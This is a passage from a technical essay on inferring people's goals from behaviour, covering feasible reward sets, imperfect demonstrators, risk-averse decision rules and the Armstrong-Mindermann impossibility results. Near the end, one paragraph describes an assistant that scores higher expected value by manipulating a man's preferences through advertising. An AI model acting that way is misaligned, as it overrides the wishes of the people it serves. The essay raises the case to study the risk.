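Q(x, u) − V(x) ≤ 0

The rewards that meet this condition in every situation make up the feasible reward set. Poiani and colleagues restate a result showing that each member has the form

R(x, u) = V(x) − γ E[ V(x′) ] − ζ(x, u)

where ζ is zero for actions the person takes and at least zero for all others. The terms in V are the potential shaping described in the first section. The penalty ζ is how much worse each rejected action would have been. Optimal behaviour shows only that these penalties aren't negative, and gives no hint of their size.

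Estimating the set can take a lot of data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), considered tasks of H steps with S situations and A actions. To estimate the set to within ε with probability 1 − δ, any method needs a number of samples on the order of at least

H³SA ( log(1/δ) + S ) / ε²

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many. This assumes the learner can sample any situation. Fixed recordings leave some situations out, so the learner can't identify the set itself. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work that estimates an inner and an outer set instead. Roughly, the outer set contains rewards that fit at least one way the person might act in the missing situations, and the inner set contains only rewards that fit every way the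 person might act in them.

### Demonstrators who fall short

People who make mistakes can reveal how large the penalties are, if the learner knows roughly how much reward their mistakes lose. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and trainees. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that each of the others loses at most a known amount ξ of total discounted reward, from any starting situation.

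Suppose Ben lives in the same house as Anna, has the same tastes, and always stays wherever he is. When he is in the hall, his loss from staying is 9 × (R(garden) − R(hall)). If the learner knows that this loss is at most 0.9, the garden can be better than the hall by at most 0.1. The set shrinks from 50% of all possible pairs to 9.5%. A bound of 9 or more would exclude nothing further, and neither would a second person who behaved exactly like Anna. Poiani and colleagues proved that, in general, an extra demonstrator limits the penalties only on actions that he takes and the optimal demonstrator doesn't, and that these limits are informative only if his loss is small.

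If the learner sees only Ben, the same bound shows that the two rooms differ by at most 0.1 but not which is better. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask how much a learner can recover when everyone it observes is like Ben. They describe each demonstrator k by an occupancy d_k, the discounted share of time that he spends on each pair of situation and action. His average reward is then r · d_k. The designer declares a bound ε_k for each person, and the feasible set contains every reward r for which

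max r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for all k

The maximum is taken over everything a person could do in that environment. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 across all pairs of situation and action, since otherwise the learner could satisfy any bound by shrinking them. The main assumption is that the declared bounds are large enough to allow every reward the learner is trying to recover.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink. It does shrink whenever the newcomer's bound is smaller than the largest loss that some remaining reward attributes to him. Kim and colleagues then bound the damage that the remaining rewards can do, measured by how much the truly optimal behaviour d* would lose under the worst of them. This loss is at most

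‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for any weighted average d of the demonstrators' occupancies, with ε the same average of their bounds. If some mixture of imperfect people comes close to optimal behaviour and their bounds are small, the learner does well.

A second theorem covers groups in which no demonstrator is close to optimal. It requires that for every badly wrong reward, there is a correct reward under which some demonstrator is almost as far from optimal as his bound allows. Under the wrong reward, the same demonstrator must be far enough from optimal to break the bound, which lets the learner discard that reward.

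Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but it requires more than a correct demonstration of every skill. For example, a driver might meet one of two junctions at random at each step, with a true reward of 0.5 for turning left at either junction and 0 for turning right. Carla turns left only at the first junction and Dev only at the second, so each earns 0.25 on average and loses 0.25 compared with always turning left. Even if the learner knows these losses exactly, the opposite reward, 0.5 for every right turn, remains in the set because it gives both drivers the same average and the same loss. The learner therefore can't tell whether left or right turns are rewarded, even though the demonstrations include the correct turn at each junction.

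Knowing that Carla and Dev each do better than someone who always turns right would settle the question, because left would then have to be better at both junctions. Kim and colleagues allow such comparisons as extra constraints. To choose a single reward from the set, they also assume that a baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators, and pick the reward that maximises the gap between the two.

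They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where the optimal policy takes the right action at every portal entrance. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss from behaving optimally under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum causal entropy learner, the loss only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that learner assigns high reward to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. In another test, each demonstrator knew more than the one before, and the last was optimal. The loss fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the maximum causal entropy learner.

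These figures are less decisive than they look. A flat reward, which values everything equally, would score a perfect 0 on this measure because all behaviour is optimal under it. The baseline comparison steers the method away from flat rewards, but the score doesn't measure how well a robot trained on the inferred reward would perform. The older learner also used β = 1 for everyone, and fitting β might have improved its results.

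A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids the first problem. Kim and colleagues used five simulated demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools, and measured how often the learned scores ranked a correct answer above an answer with at most one wrong tool call. A flat reward would score 0.5. The new method scored 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with five, while the maximum entropy learner averaged 0.323. This is good evidence that the constraints help a learner find one reward among many. Neither experiment tested a learner that kept the whole set and chose actions acceptable across it.

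### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

The same approach works when the agent's goal is known but its beliefs are uncertain. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider how to predict an AI system's choices in a new environment. The system maximises a known measure of success according to its own model of cause and effect. Bellot and colleagues keep every model that fits the observed behaviour and rule out a decision only if some alternative looks better to the agent under all of them.

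In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients recover under treatment 1, and half of them (20% of all patients) recover under treatment 0. The system has learned these figures correctly. Doctors now want to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has corrected. For the 60% who would otherwise have unhealthy blood pressure, the data don't show how well either treatment works after the correction. The system might therefore believe that treatment 1 now cures anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and that treatment 0 cures anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference between the two cure rates, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

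The answer would be different if 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with and the treatments worked equally well for them. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 90% of patients and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues proved exact conditions of this kind for cases where an outsider fixes some variable at a known value. They also proved that if the system knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot use past behaviour to rule out any choice the system might make.

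Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs can differ from the true frequencies by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If it pursues a proxy for health that agrees with at least 90% of true recoveries, the limit is −0.64. If an agent ignores small differences in value, the observer can rule out a decision only if an alternative is better by more than some margin λ. These results also apply to the misreading commuter. Even an observer who knows she wants to arrive early can't be sure which train she will take in a new city without knowing what she believes about its timetable.

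### Choosing an action

A learner that keeps several possible goals still has to choose an action. Suppose option X is worth 10 under goal A and −5 under goal B, option Y is worth 2 under both, and the learner assigns A a probability of 0.8.

| | Goal A | Goal B | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | −5 | 7 | −5 | 7 |
| Option Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

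X has an expected value of 7 and Y has 2, and X's would be higher whenever the probability of A was above 47%. A learner using the worst-case rule chooses Y, because its lowest value is higher than X's. Regret is the difference between an option's value and that of the best option under the same goal. Y has a regret of 8 if the goal is A, and X has a regret of 7 if it is B, so a learner that minimises its largest regret chooses X.

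Only the expected-value rule uses the probability of 0.8. The other two rules suit a feasible set, which comes without probabilities, but both have drawbacks. The worst-case rule would still choose Y if X were worth 1,000 under goal A. The regret rule can change its choice when an option is added that none of the three rules would choose. If a third option is worth −20 under A and 5 under B, the regret of X under B rises from 7 to 10 while the largest regret of Y stays at 8, so the rule now chooses Y.

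### Weighing the bad tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, wanted something between expected value and the worst case. They argue that expected value can be reckless when mistakes are dangerous, while planning for the worst reward can produce a robot that never crosses an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over rewards and chooses the policy that maximises

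λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst part of the distribution. The parameter α sets the size of that part, so α = 0.9 means the worst 10%. The learner optimizes only expected value at λ = 1 and only CVaR at λ = 0.

With α = 0.9 in the example above, the worst 10% for option X falls entirely under goal B, so its CVaR is −5. X then scores 7λ − 5(1 − λ) and Y scores 2, so the learner chooses X if λ is above about 0.58. If the probability of B were only 1%, the worst 10% would be one part at −5 and nine parts at 10. The CVaR of X would then be 8.5, and the learner would choose X at any λ. The worst-case rule would choose Y at any nonzero probability of goal B.

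Brown and colleagues first tried the method on a factory whose machines become more likely to cause expensive damage as they age. Doing nothing was cheaper on average, so at λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. At values in between, the average return was slightly lower, but returns in the worst cases were much better.

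In a second test, the learner saw one demonstration that stayed on the white squares of a grid and avoided the red ones. It then had to find its way out from a corner that the demonstration had not covered, where the shortest route crossed red squares. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of BROIL, one that measured a policy's own return and one that measured its return relative to the demonstrator's. Even at λ = 0, the first took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a longer route crosses more of them. The second avoided red squares altogether. Both were cautious, but they measured bad results differently, so a designer has to decide what counts as a bad result before choosing how much to avoid it.

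BROIL did better than a worst-case method and a maximum entropy method on average return and CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues calculated these scores from the same distribution over rewards that BROIL had used for optimisation, so the comparison doesn't show how BROIL would do if that distribution were wrong. They say the method doesn't guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended BROIL to tasks with continuous situations and actions.

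### Are the sets useful, and are they right?

Feasible sets are often very wide, and a learner that considers almost everything possible may have no basis for acting. But even a wide set can be enough to settle a particular decision. Half of all possible rewards fit Anna's behaviour, and going to the garden is optimal under every one of them. If the house gains a balcony that Anna has never been able to visit, however, those rewards differ completely on whether she would like it, and a learner that reported a single reward would hide this. A learner that keeps the set could ask her, or watch her in other settings, much as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. When neither is possible, the learner needs a further assumption to choose among the rewards, and the advantage of keeping the set is mostly that this assumption is visible.

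Absurd goals are harder to deal with. A reward under which red floors are lava may fit every demonstration, and under the worst-case rule it can then determine what the robot does. CVaR largely ignores such a reward if its probability is low, but it needs a probability for each reward. Brown and colleagues obtained their probabilities in the grid from a Boltzmann model with β = 10, which is the kind of assumption that feasible sets were meant to avoid. A designer could instead exclude absurd rewards by hand, but might also exclude an unusual one that someone actually holds. Discounting strange goals therefore seems to require some view about which goals are strange.

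The bound on suboptimality is also an assumption about how people act. It is a loose demonstrator model that maps each goal to a set of policies instead of one, although Kim and colleagues call their framework model-free. Skalse and Abate's doubt that any behavioural model can be free of error applies here too. Suppose the commuter's choice of the slow train is suboptimal by 0.3 on the learner's scale, and the designer sets the bound at 0.1. The set of possible rewards then excludes her true reward, and the learner cannot recover it by being cautious about the rewards that remain.

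The learner may get no warning of this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward, namely one that gives 0 to the actions the policy takes and −1 to all others. So if the learner assumes that a single demonstrator is optimal, the feasible set is never empty, however badly the demonstrator behaves. Kim and colleagues' set is never empty either, because a flat reward satisfies every bound. Comparisons between demonstrators can help, since a flat reward can't make one person better than another. If the bounds and the comparisons contradict each other, the set becomes empty and the designer knows that something is wrong.

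A bound on the demonstrator's loss is easier to get right than a full model of how they act. It only has to be large enough, and it covers slips, habits and false beliefs alike, as long as the total loss they cause stays within it. On Kim and colleagues' scale, a bound of 1 is always true but rules nothing out. It is hard to find a bound that is both true and useful, because the loss depends on the reward the learner is trying to infer. For instance, a racing team can time its trainee drivers, but their lap times bound their loss only if speed is all the drivers care about.

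When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, though they acknowledge that more principled methods are needed. Calibration tasks like those of Ghosal and colleagues could provide one, because an experimenter who assigns the reward can measure how much of it each person fails to collect. This loss would be a reasonable bound for similar tasks, but it could be far too small if the person read the timetable correctly in the city used for calibration and misread it in another.

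## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they act?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how people act, not even a bound on how much reward they lose. They made the problem otherwise easy by giving the learner full knowledge of the environment and the person's policy. It can therefore already predict everything she will do, and watching her for longer would not help.

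The learner still has to split the policy into a goal and a way of acting. Armstrong and Mindermann call the demonstrator model a planner, which is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward together explain the policy π if

p(R) = π

Anna, who always goes to the garden and stays there, shows how little this requires:

| Planner | Reward | What would help Anna |
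|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the actions with the highest total reward | Garden 1, hall 0 | An easier way into the garden |
| Anti-rational: takes the actions with the lowest total reward | Garden −1, hall 0 | A locked garden door |
| Indifferent: goes to the garden whatever the reward | Any reward at all | Anything, depending on the reward |

All three rows predict the same behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the first row gives the second. Every planner p has a negative, −p, which does with a reward R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs cancel, so if (p, R) explains a policy, (−p, −R) explains it equally well. Nothing Anna does could therefore be evidence against her being anti-rational, though hardly anyone would believe that she is.

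### The no-free-lunch result

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the kind of planner in the third row of the table, which ignores the reward and always returns π. Half of all reward pairs fitted Anna's behaviour when the learner assumed that she was optimal, but without that assumption they all fit.

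Choosing actions cautiously doesn't avoid this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. This is because a policy's regret under a reward R and its regret under the negative reward −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R. If that gap is 10, a policy with a regret of 2 under R has a regret of 8 under −R, and the best compromise has a regret of 5 under both. The result is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't show how likely such a reward is.

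### Preferring the simplest explanation

Similar results hold for learning in general, and the usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result concerns this remedy. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They assume a programming language in which a few elementary operations are short to write, such as applying a planner to a reward or negating both. Let c be the most that these operations can add to a program's length. They proved that the complexity of some degenerate pairs is at most c greater than that of the simplest pair that fits the policy.

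One of these pairs combines the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. On that account, Anna goes to the garden because she values doing exactly what she does. The negative of this pair also qualifies.

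The proof builds a degenerate pair from the simplest pair that fits the policy. Suppose the shortest program for that simplest pair is K bits long. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. These steps add at most c bits, so the new program has at most K + c bits. No pair that fits has a program shorter than K bits, so the degenerate pair's complexity is within c bits of the minimum. A similar argument shows that the complexities of any pair and its negative differ by at most c bits.

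Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs described above, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a hybrid could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

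### Is the true explanation more complicated?

These proofs show that bad explanations are short, but not that the true one is longer. For that, Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a conjecture that any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is well above the minimum length. They say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative, because anyone who could formally define "reasonable" would probably have solved the problem already.

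Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that the degenerate pairs lack, namely how far each of the person's actions falls short of what she wants. For example, people will pay more for goods after being reminded of a high number, even one as irrelevant as the last digits of their social security number. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this error and the reason it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Under the indifferent planner with zero reward, no action is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on how the question is worded. They also cite the long failure to find a simple rule for separating people's values from their mistakes.

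The conjecture could still be false. Suppose the brain stores values and compares options against them, with various errors. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then contain the true planner and the true reward as parts, and every degenerate pair would be slightly longer because it would have to be built from them. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Human errors may be very complicated, but a program that predicts behaviour has to reproduce them anyway. It is unclear whether labelling them as errors takes much more information. The variation in human judgement suggests that it does, since someone has to choose between the competing labels.

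The size of the constant c also matters, because under the standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a pair's probability. A pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable, so the degenerate pairs could be within c of the minimum and still have very little weight. This objection applies less to the reversed pair. A program that maximises one set of numbers need not be shorter than a program that minimises another, and nothing in either program marks the numbers as rewards that Anna seeks or costs that she avoids. Any difference in length probably depends more on the programming language than on Anna.

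The first theorem therefore holds, and it alone shows that behaviour can't identify a goal without some assumption about the planner. The second theorem makes it doubtful that simplicity could serve as that assumption, but doesn't rule it out.

### What more data can do

For joint inference, it follows that some uncertainty never goes away. Suppose two pairs of goal and strategy, (θ₁, φ₁) and (θ₂, φ₂), predict the same action probabilities in every situation. Each observation multiplies the learner's belief in both by the same number, so after any number of observations t,

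bₜ(θ₁, φ₁) / bₜ(θ₂, φ₂) = b₀(θ₁, φ₁) / b₀(θ₂, φ₂)

Suppose the learner initially thinks that Anna is 90% likely to be rational and 10% likely to be anti-rational, and that she is equally likely to prefer the garden or the hall. It can't predict her first choice, but after seeing her go to the garden once, it can predict that she will always go there, because she would do so under both remaining explanations. That visit also raises the probability that she prefers the garden to 90%, and further visits don't change it. Like the 60% in the braking example, the 90% comes entirely from the prior.

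An anti-rational Anna is far-fetched, but the same ambiguity arises in realistic cases. Rawat and Rust point out that econometrics and machine learning use almost the same exponential formula for choice probabilities, with different explanations. In the econometric version, the person always picks the best option, and her choices look random only because the observer doesn't see everything she considers. In the Boltzmann model, she sometimes picks a worse option.

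Suppose a fast train is worth 1 more to a commuter than a slow one, and β = 1. Both versions predict that she takes the fast train 73% of the time. If she takes the slow train by mistake, an assistant that always books the fast train raises her average value from 0.73 to 1. If she takes the slow train for a reason, perhaps because a friend is on it, the same assistant lowers her average value from 1.31 to 1. Under the econometric model, she gains the extra 0.31 from being able to choose each day. Her travel record is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the assistant would help or harm her.

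### Christiano's goal inference problem

In a post titled *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines having a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

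Christiano argues that modelling mistakes is the hard part. If the aim is to do a task as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, but even a perfectly accurate one leads only to imitation. To do better than the expert, a system needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. The model of errors supplies this information, so he calls it "the main affair". Accuracy can't guide the choice of that model, because different ways of dividing the same behaviour into goals and errors can predict it equally well.

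Christiano also doubts that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so "reproductive success" may be the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising, but nobody wants an assistant to pursue it. He suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

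Christiano offers no theorem, and he makes an exception for narrow domains. A simple error model may be close enough for driving from one place to another, because people do this fairly well and what counts as a mistake is usually obvious. He doesn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Impatience as a test case

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post from the same series as Christiano's, describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A day's work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her an unknown reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

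They compared two learners. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that finishing wasn't worth the work to her. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned almost to its starting point. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never became confident that Alice didn't care about the paper. Both learners had the same nine days of data, so the difference came from the explanations each one allowed for.

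The second learner assumes that discounting is part of how Alice acts, but it could be part of what she wants. Suppose someone chooses 10 pounds today over 15 pounds tomorrow. Perhaps she values money tomorrow at 60% of money today, which makes the 15 pounds worth 9 to her. Or perhaps she values both days equally, but gives tomorrow only 60% of its proper weight when she chooses. If the same discounting applies to all her choices, the two descriptions lead to the same choice in every situation. But an assistant looking after her savings should pay out 10 pounds today under the first description and wait for the 15 under the second.

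### Why restricted families can be identified

Economists estimate discounting from behaviour, and the theorems don't rule this out. The first theorem assumes that the planner can be any function from rewards to policies. If the learner considers only a limited family of planner-reward pairs, each pair may produce a different policy. Enough data will then identify the right pair, provided that the family contains it.

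Suppose the learner assumes that a person multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each day of delay, and by a further factor κ if it comes any later than today. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and κ measures present bias. Suppose also that twice as much money is worth twice as much to her. She is indifferent between 10 pounds today and 20 tomorrow, so κγ = 0.5. She is also indifferent between 10 pounds in seven days and 12.50 in eight. Both rewards are in the future, so κ cancels out and γ = 0.8. Substituting this into the first equation gives κ = 0.625, so the two choices determine both γ and κ.

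Outside such experiments, the learner usually has to infer the rewards too. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proved that data on how people's choices change over time can identify γ, κ and the immediate rewards together in problems that end at a fixed time. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, also considered problems with no fixed end. They rely on exclusion restrictions, which are typically assumptions that some circumstance affects a person's prospects without affecting her immediate reward. The data and these assumptions give a system of polynomial equations for the two discount factors.

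Abbring and colleagues found that the equations usually identify the factors, but that the factors are hard to estimate precisely. The clearest sign of present bias is a change of mind like the one at the doughnut shop, and exclusion restrictions don't capture such reversals well. Both papers also assume that people are sophisticated rather than naive about their present bias.

Even a precise estimate of κ = 0.625 describes only the pattern of her choices. An assistant that regards present bias as a mistake will set κ to 1 when it plans for her, and one that regards it as a preference will keep it at 0.625. People sometimes put their savings where they can't reach them, which may mean that they see their impatience as a mistake, but could also mean that what they want on Sunday conflicts with what they will want on Monday. The assistant still has to decide which day's wishes to follow, and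 her choices on the two days aren't enough to decide that.

### Watching one person in several environments

Another reply is that a learner who sees the same person in enough different circumstances will eventually work out what she wants. This is largely true if the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the person follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known discount factor, and the reward depends on the situation and the action, behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping. If the reward depends only on the situation, behaviour can identify it up to an added constant, provided that different actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes. Cao and colleagues showed that observing behaviour in other environments can remove more of the ambiguity. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the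 learner creates this variety itself by changing another agent's environment and observing how the agent responds. The paper also assumes that this agent is noisily optimal.

New environments can also rule out some wrong planners. Suppose Anna reaches the garden by pressing the left of two buttons. A greedy planner combined with a reward for pressing the left button could explain this. If someone rewires the buttons and Anna starts pressing the right one, that explanation fails unless the reward can depend on the wiring. A rational Anna who likes the garden would switch buttons without any change in her reward.

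An anti-rational Anna who dislikes the garden would also switch buttons. Since −p(−R) equals p(R) in every environment, no set of environments can separate a pair from its negative. Observing more environments can't rule out the indifferent planner either, because it can include whatever she does in each new one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat this ambiguity as different in kind from the familiar ones, which a learner can ignore or remove by observing optimal behaviour in enough environments. More environments also can't separate the two readings of impatience if the person discounts the same way in all of them.

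### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. For example, the learner could assume that a choice people regret was a mistake. Then, if Alice says on the eighth day that she wishes she had started earlier, the learner would treat her delay as a failure to act on what she wants.

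Such rules are hard to state in general. People also express regret out of politeness, or because others expect it, so the learner needs another rule for when to believe them. The post *Normative assumptions* makes a similar point with variations on the experiment about irrelevant numbers. In one, the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead of mentioning a number, and the buyer presumably pays more after a compliment. In another, the buyer also knows that the exchange will be broadcast. The post classes the effect of a random number as a bias, the effect of a public insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of a private insult as somewhere in between. The behaviour is much the same each time, so whether an effect counts as a bias must depend on what people think should influence a price.

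People make such judgements all the time. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer one another's goals even from actions that fail. The first theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. This reply is the most encouraging because it suggests that workable assumptions exist and that a learner could copy them.

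The shared assumptions probably work best where people agree, for example that someone who reaches for a cup and knocks it over has made a mistake. They help less with impatience, because people disagree about whether someone who spends her savings early is making a mistake or doing what she wants. Agreement also doesn't show that a judgement is correct. A learner that copied one culture's assumptions would apply them to people from another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

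Schwarzer and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a learner must either assume a model of the demonstrator or learn one from tasks with known rewards. The second option still requires the normative assumption that people want the goals an experimenter assigns them. This is more plausible for someone landing a simulated spacecraft than for someone deciding how much to save.

If the assistant can influence the person, an assumption that makes the wrong explanation improbable may not be enough. Suppose an assistant can either leave a man's tastes alone or use manipulative advertising to make him buy a different product. After the advertising, his behaviour fits two explanations: his wants are the same and the advertising has overridden them, or he really wants the new product. Leaving him alone is worth 5 under both. The assistant can choose a product that is easy to supply, so manipulating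 him is worth 10 if he really wants it and 4.8 if he doesn't. Even if the assistant gives the second explanation a probability of only 10%, manipulation has the higher expected value, at 5.32. Armstrong and Mindermann use an argument of this form to show that an assistant may gain by overriding people's preferences even when it considers the explanation that favours doing so unlikely.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help show what they want when their behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from a very confident opponent. She may want to win the money and judge from her cards that she will, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, even though the goals are opposites. If she were a computer program, someone could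 read the code and see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low.

That works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such names. Suppose a scan showed that one process in Alice's brain pushes her towards finishing the paper and another towards taking another evening off. This would explain why she puts the work off, but someone would still have to decide which process represents what she wants.

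## How much a wrong demonstrator model distorts the inferred goal

Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in two steps. Her discount factor is 0.6, so the later reward is worth 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to her now, and she takes the 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the later reward by 0.9² = 0.81. To explain her choice, the observer has to conclude that the later reward is less than about 1.23.

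Watching her choose many times doesn't correct the error. If she is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β and the size of the immediate reward, the observer can infer from her choice frequencies that taking the 1 is worth 0.28 more to her than waiting. The observer then solves 1 − 0.81r = 0.28 and concludes that the later reward is worth 0.89. This implies that she would prefer the 1 even if both rewards came at the same time, which is false.

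As with the commuter who misread the timetable, the two errors offset each other while the choice stays the same, so they do harm only when someone uses the inferred reward elsewhere. If the later reward comes after one step, it is worth 1.2 to her and she would rather wait, but the observer values it at 0.80 and chooses the immediate reward of 1 for her. The observer also chooses the immediate reward for a patient user with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.9, even though waiting two steps is worth 1.62 to that user. Both choices are wrong whether the first person's impatience is a bias or a preference.

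### Which errors leave the answer intact

In their 2023 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. They write f for the learner's demonstrator model and g for the rule that the person really follows. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). They use two standards for whether R′ is good enough. The weaker one requires R′ and R\* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. By either standard, f is robust to g if:

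- f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies the same, so the learner would succeed if its model were right;
- f can produce every policy that g produces;
- f and g are different.

The Boltzmann model does fairly well by the weaker standard. A learner that uses it takes the most frequent action in each situation to be the best one. Skalse and Abate proved that such a learner always recovers the right optimal policies if and only if

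argmax π(u | x) = argmax Q(x, u; θ)

in every situation x. In words, the person's most likely actions must be exactly the best ones. The proof also requires that she takes every action with some probability, though most sensible algorithms could probably do without this.

For example, suppose she repeatedly chooses among options worth 10, 9 and 0, taking the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner correctly identifies the best option but infers that the other two are equally good. If the best option runs out, the learner has no reason to offer her the option worth 9 over the one worth 0. The condition therefore allows for slips, even ones that don't follow the Boltzmann formula, but not for regular mistakes like those of the commuter who takes the slow train every morning.

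A Boltzmann learner can recover the full ranking of policies only if the person is also Boltzmann-rational, with a β that may depend on her reward function but not on the situation. Lerner's driver is reliable on an open road and erratic at junctions, so a standard Boltzmann learner would infer the right optimal policies but might rank the rest wrongly. If the learner is wrong only about the value of β, only the scale of the inferred rewards is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues did find that overestimating β caused harm, but their learner had only five responses, whereas the theorem assumes unlimited data.

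The maximum causal entropy model likewise recovers the full ranking only if everything in it except the weight α is correct. It can lead to the wrong optimal policies even when the person follows the very similar Boltzmann model. For example, if the traveller at the fork is Boltzmann-rational, a maximum causal entropy learner infers that the single route on the right is worth α log 2 (about 0.69α) more than either of the two routes on the left.

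The optimality model tolerates no error. A learner that uses it assumes that the actions a person takes in a situation are all of the best ones available and no others. If three routes are equally good and she always takes the same one, the learner infers that the other two are worse. If she ever takes a worse route by mistake, the learner infers that this route is as good as the best one.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

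All three models fail both standards if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition function. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor causes this failure in every model where potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour, and that a wrong transition function causes it in every model where redistributing reward among an action's outcomes doesn't affect behaviour. They expect these results to cover most natural models.

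An example with a loan shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose two people, both with a discount factor of 0.90, can either go home directly, which is worth 5, or take a detour. The detour is worth nothing to the first person. It gives the second person a loan of 900 on the first step, which they repay with 1,000 on the next, so it is also worth nothing to them (900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0). Both people therefore go home directly, and a learner infers the same reward for both. But at a discount factor of 0.89, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = 10, which makes the detour the second person's best route. A learner that plans with 0.89 must therefore be wrong about one of them.

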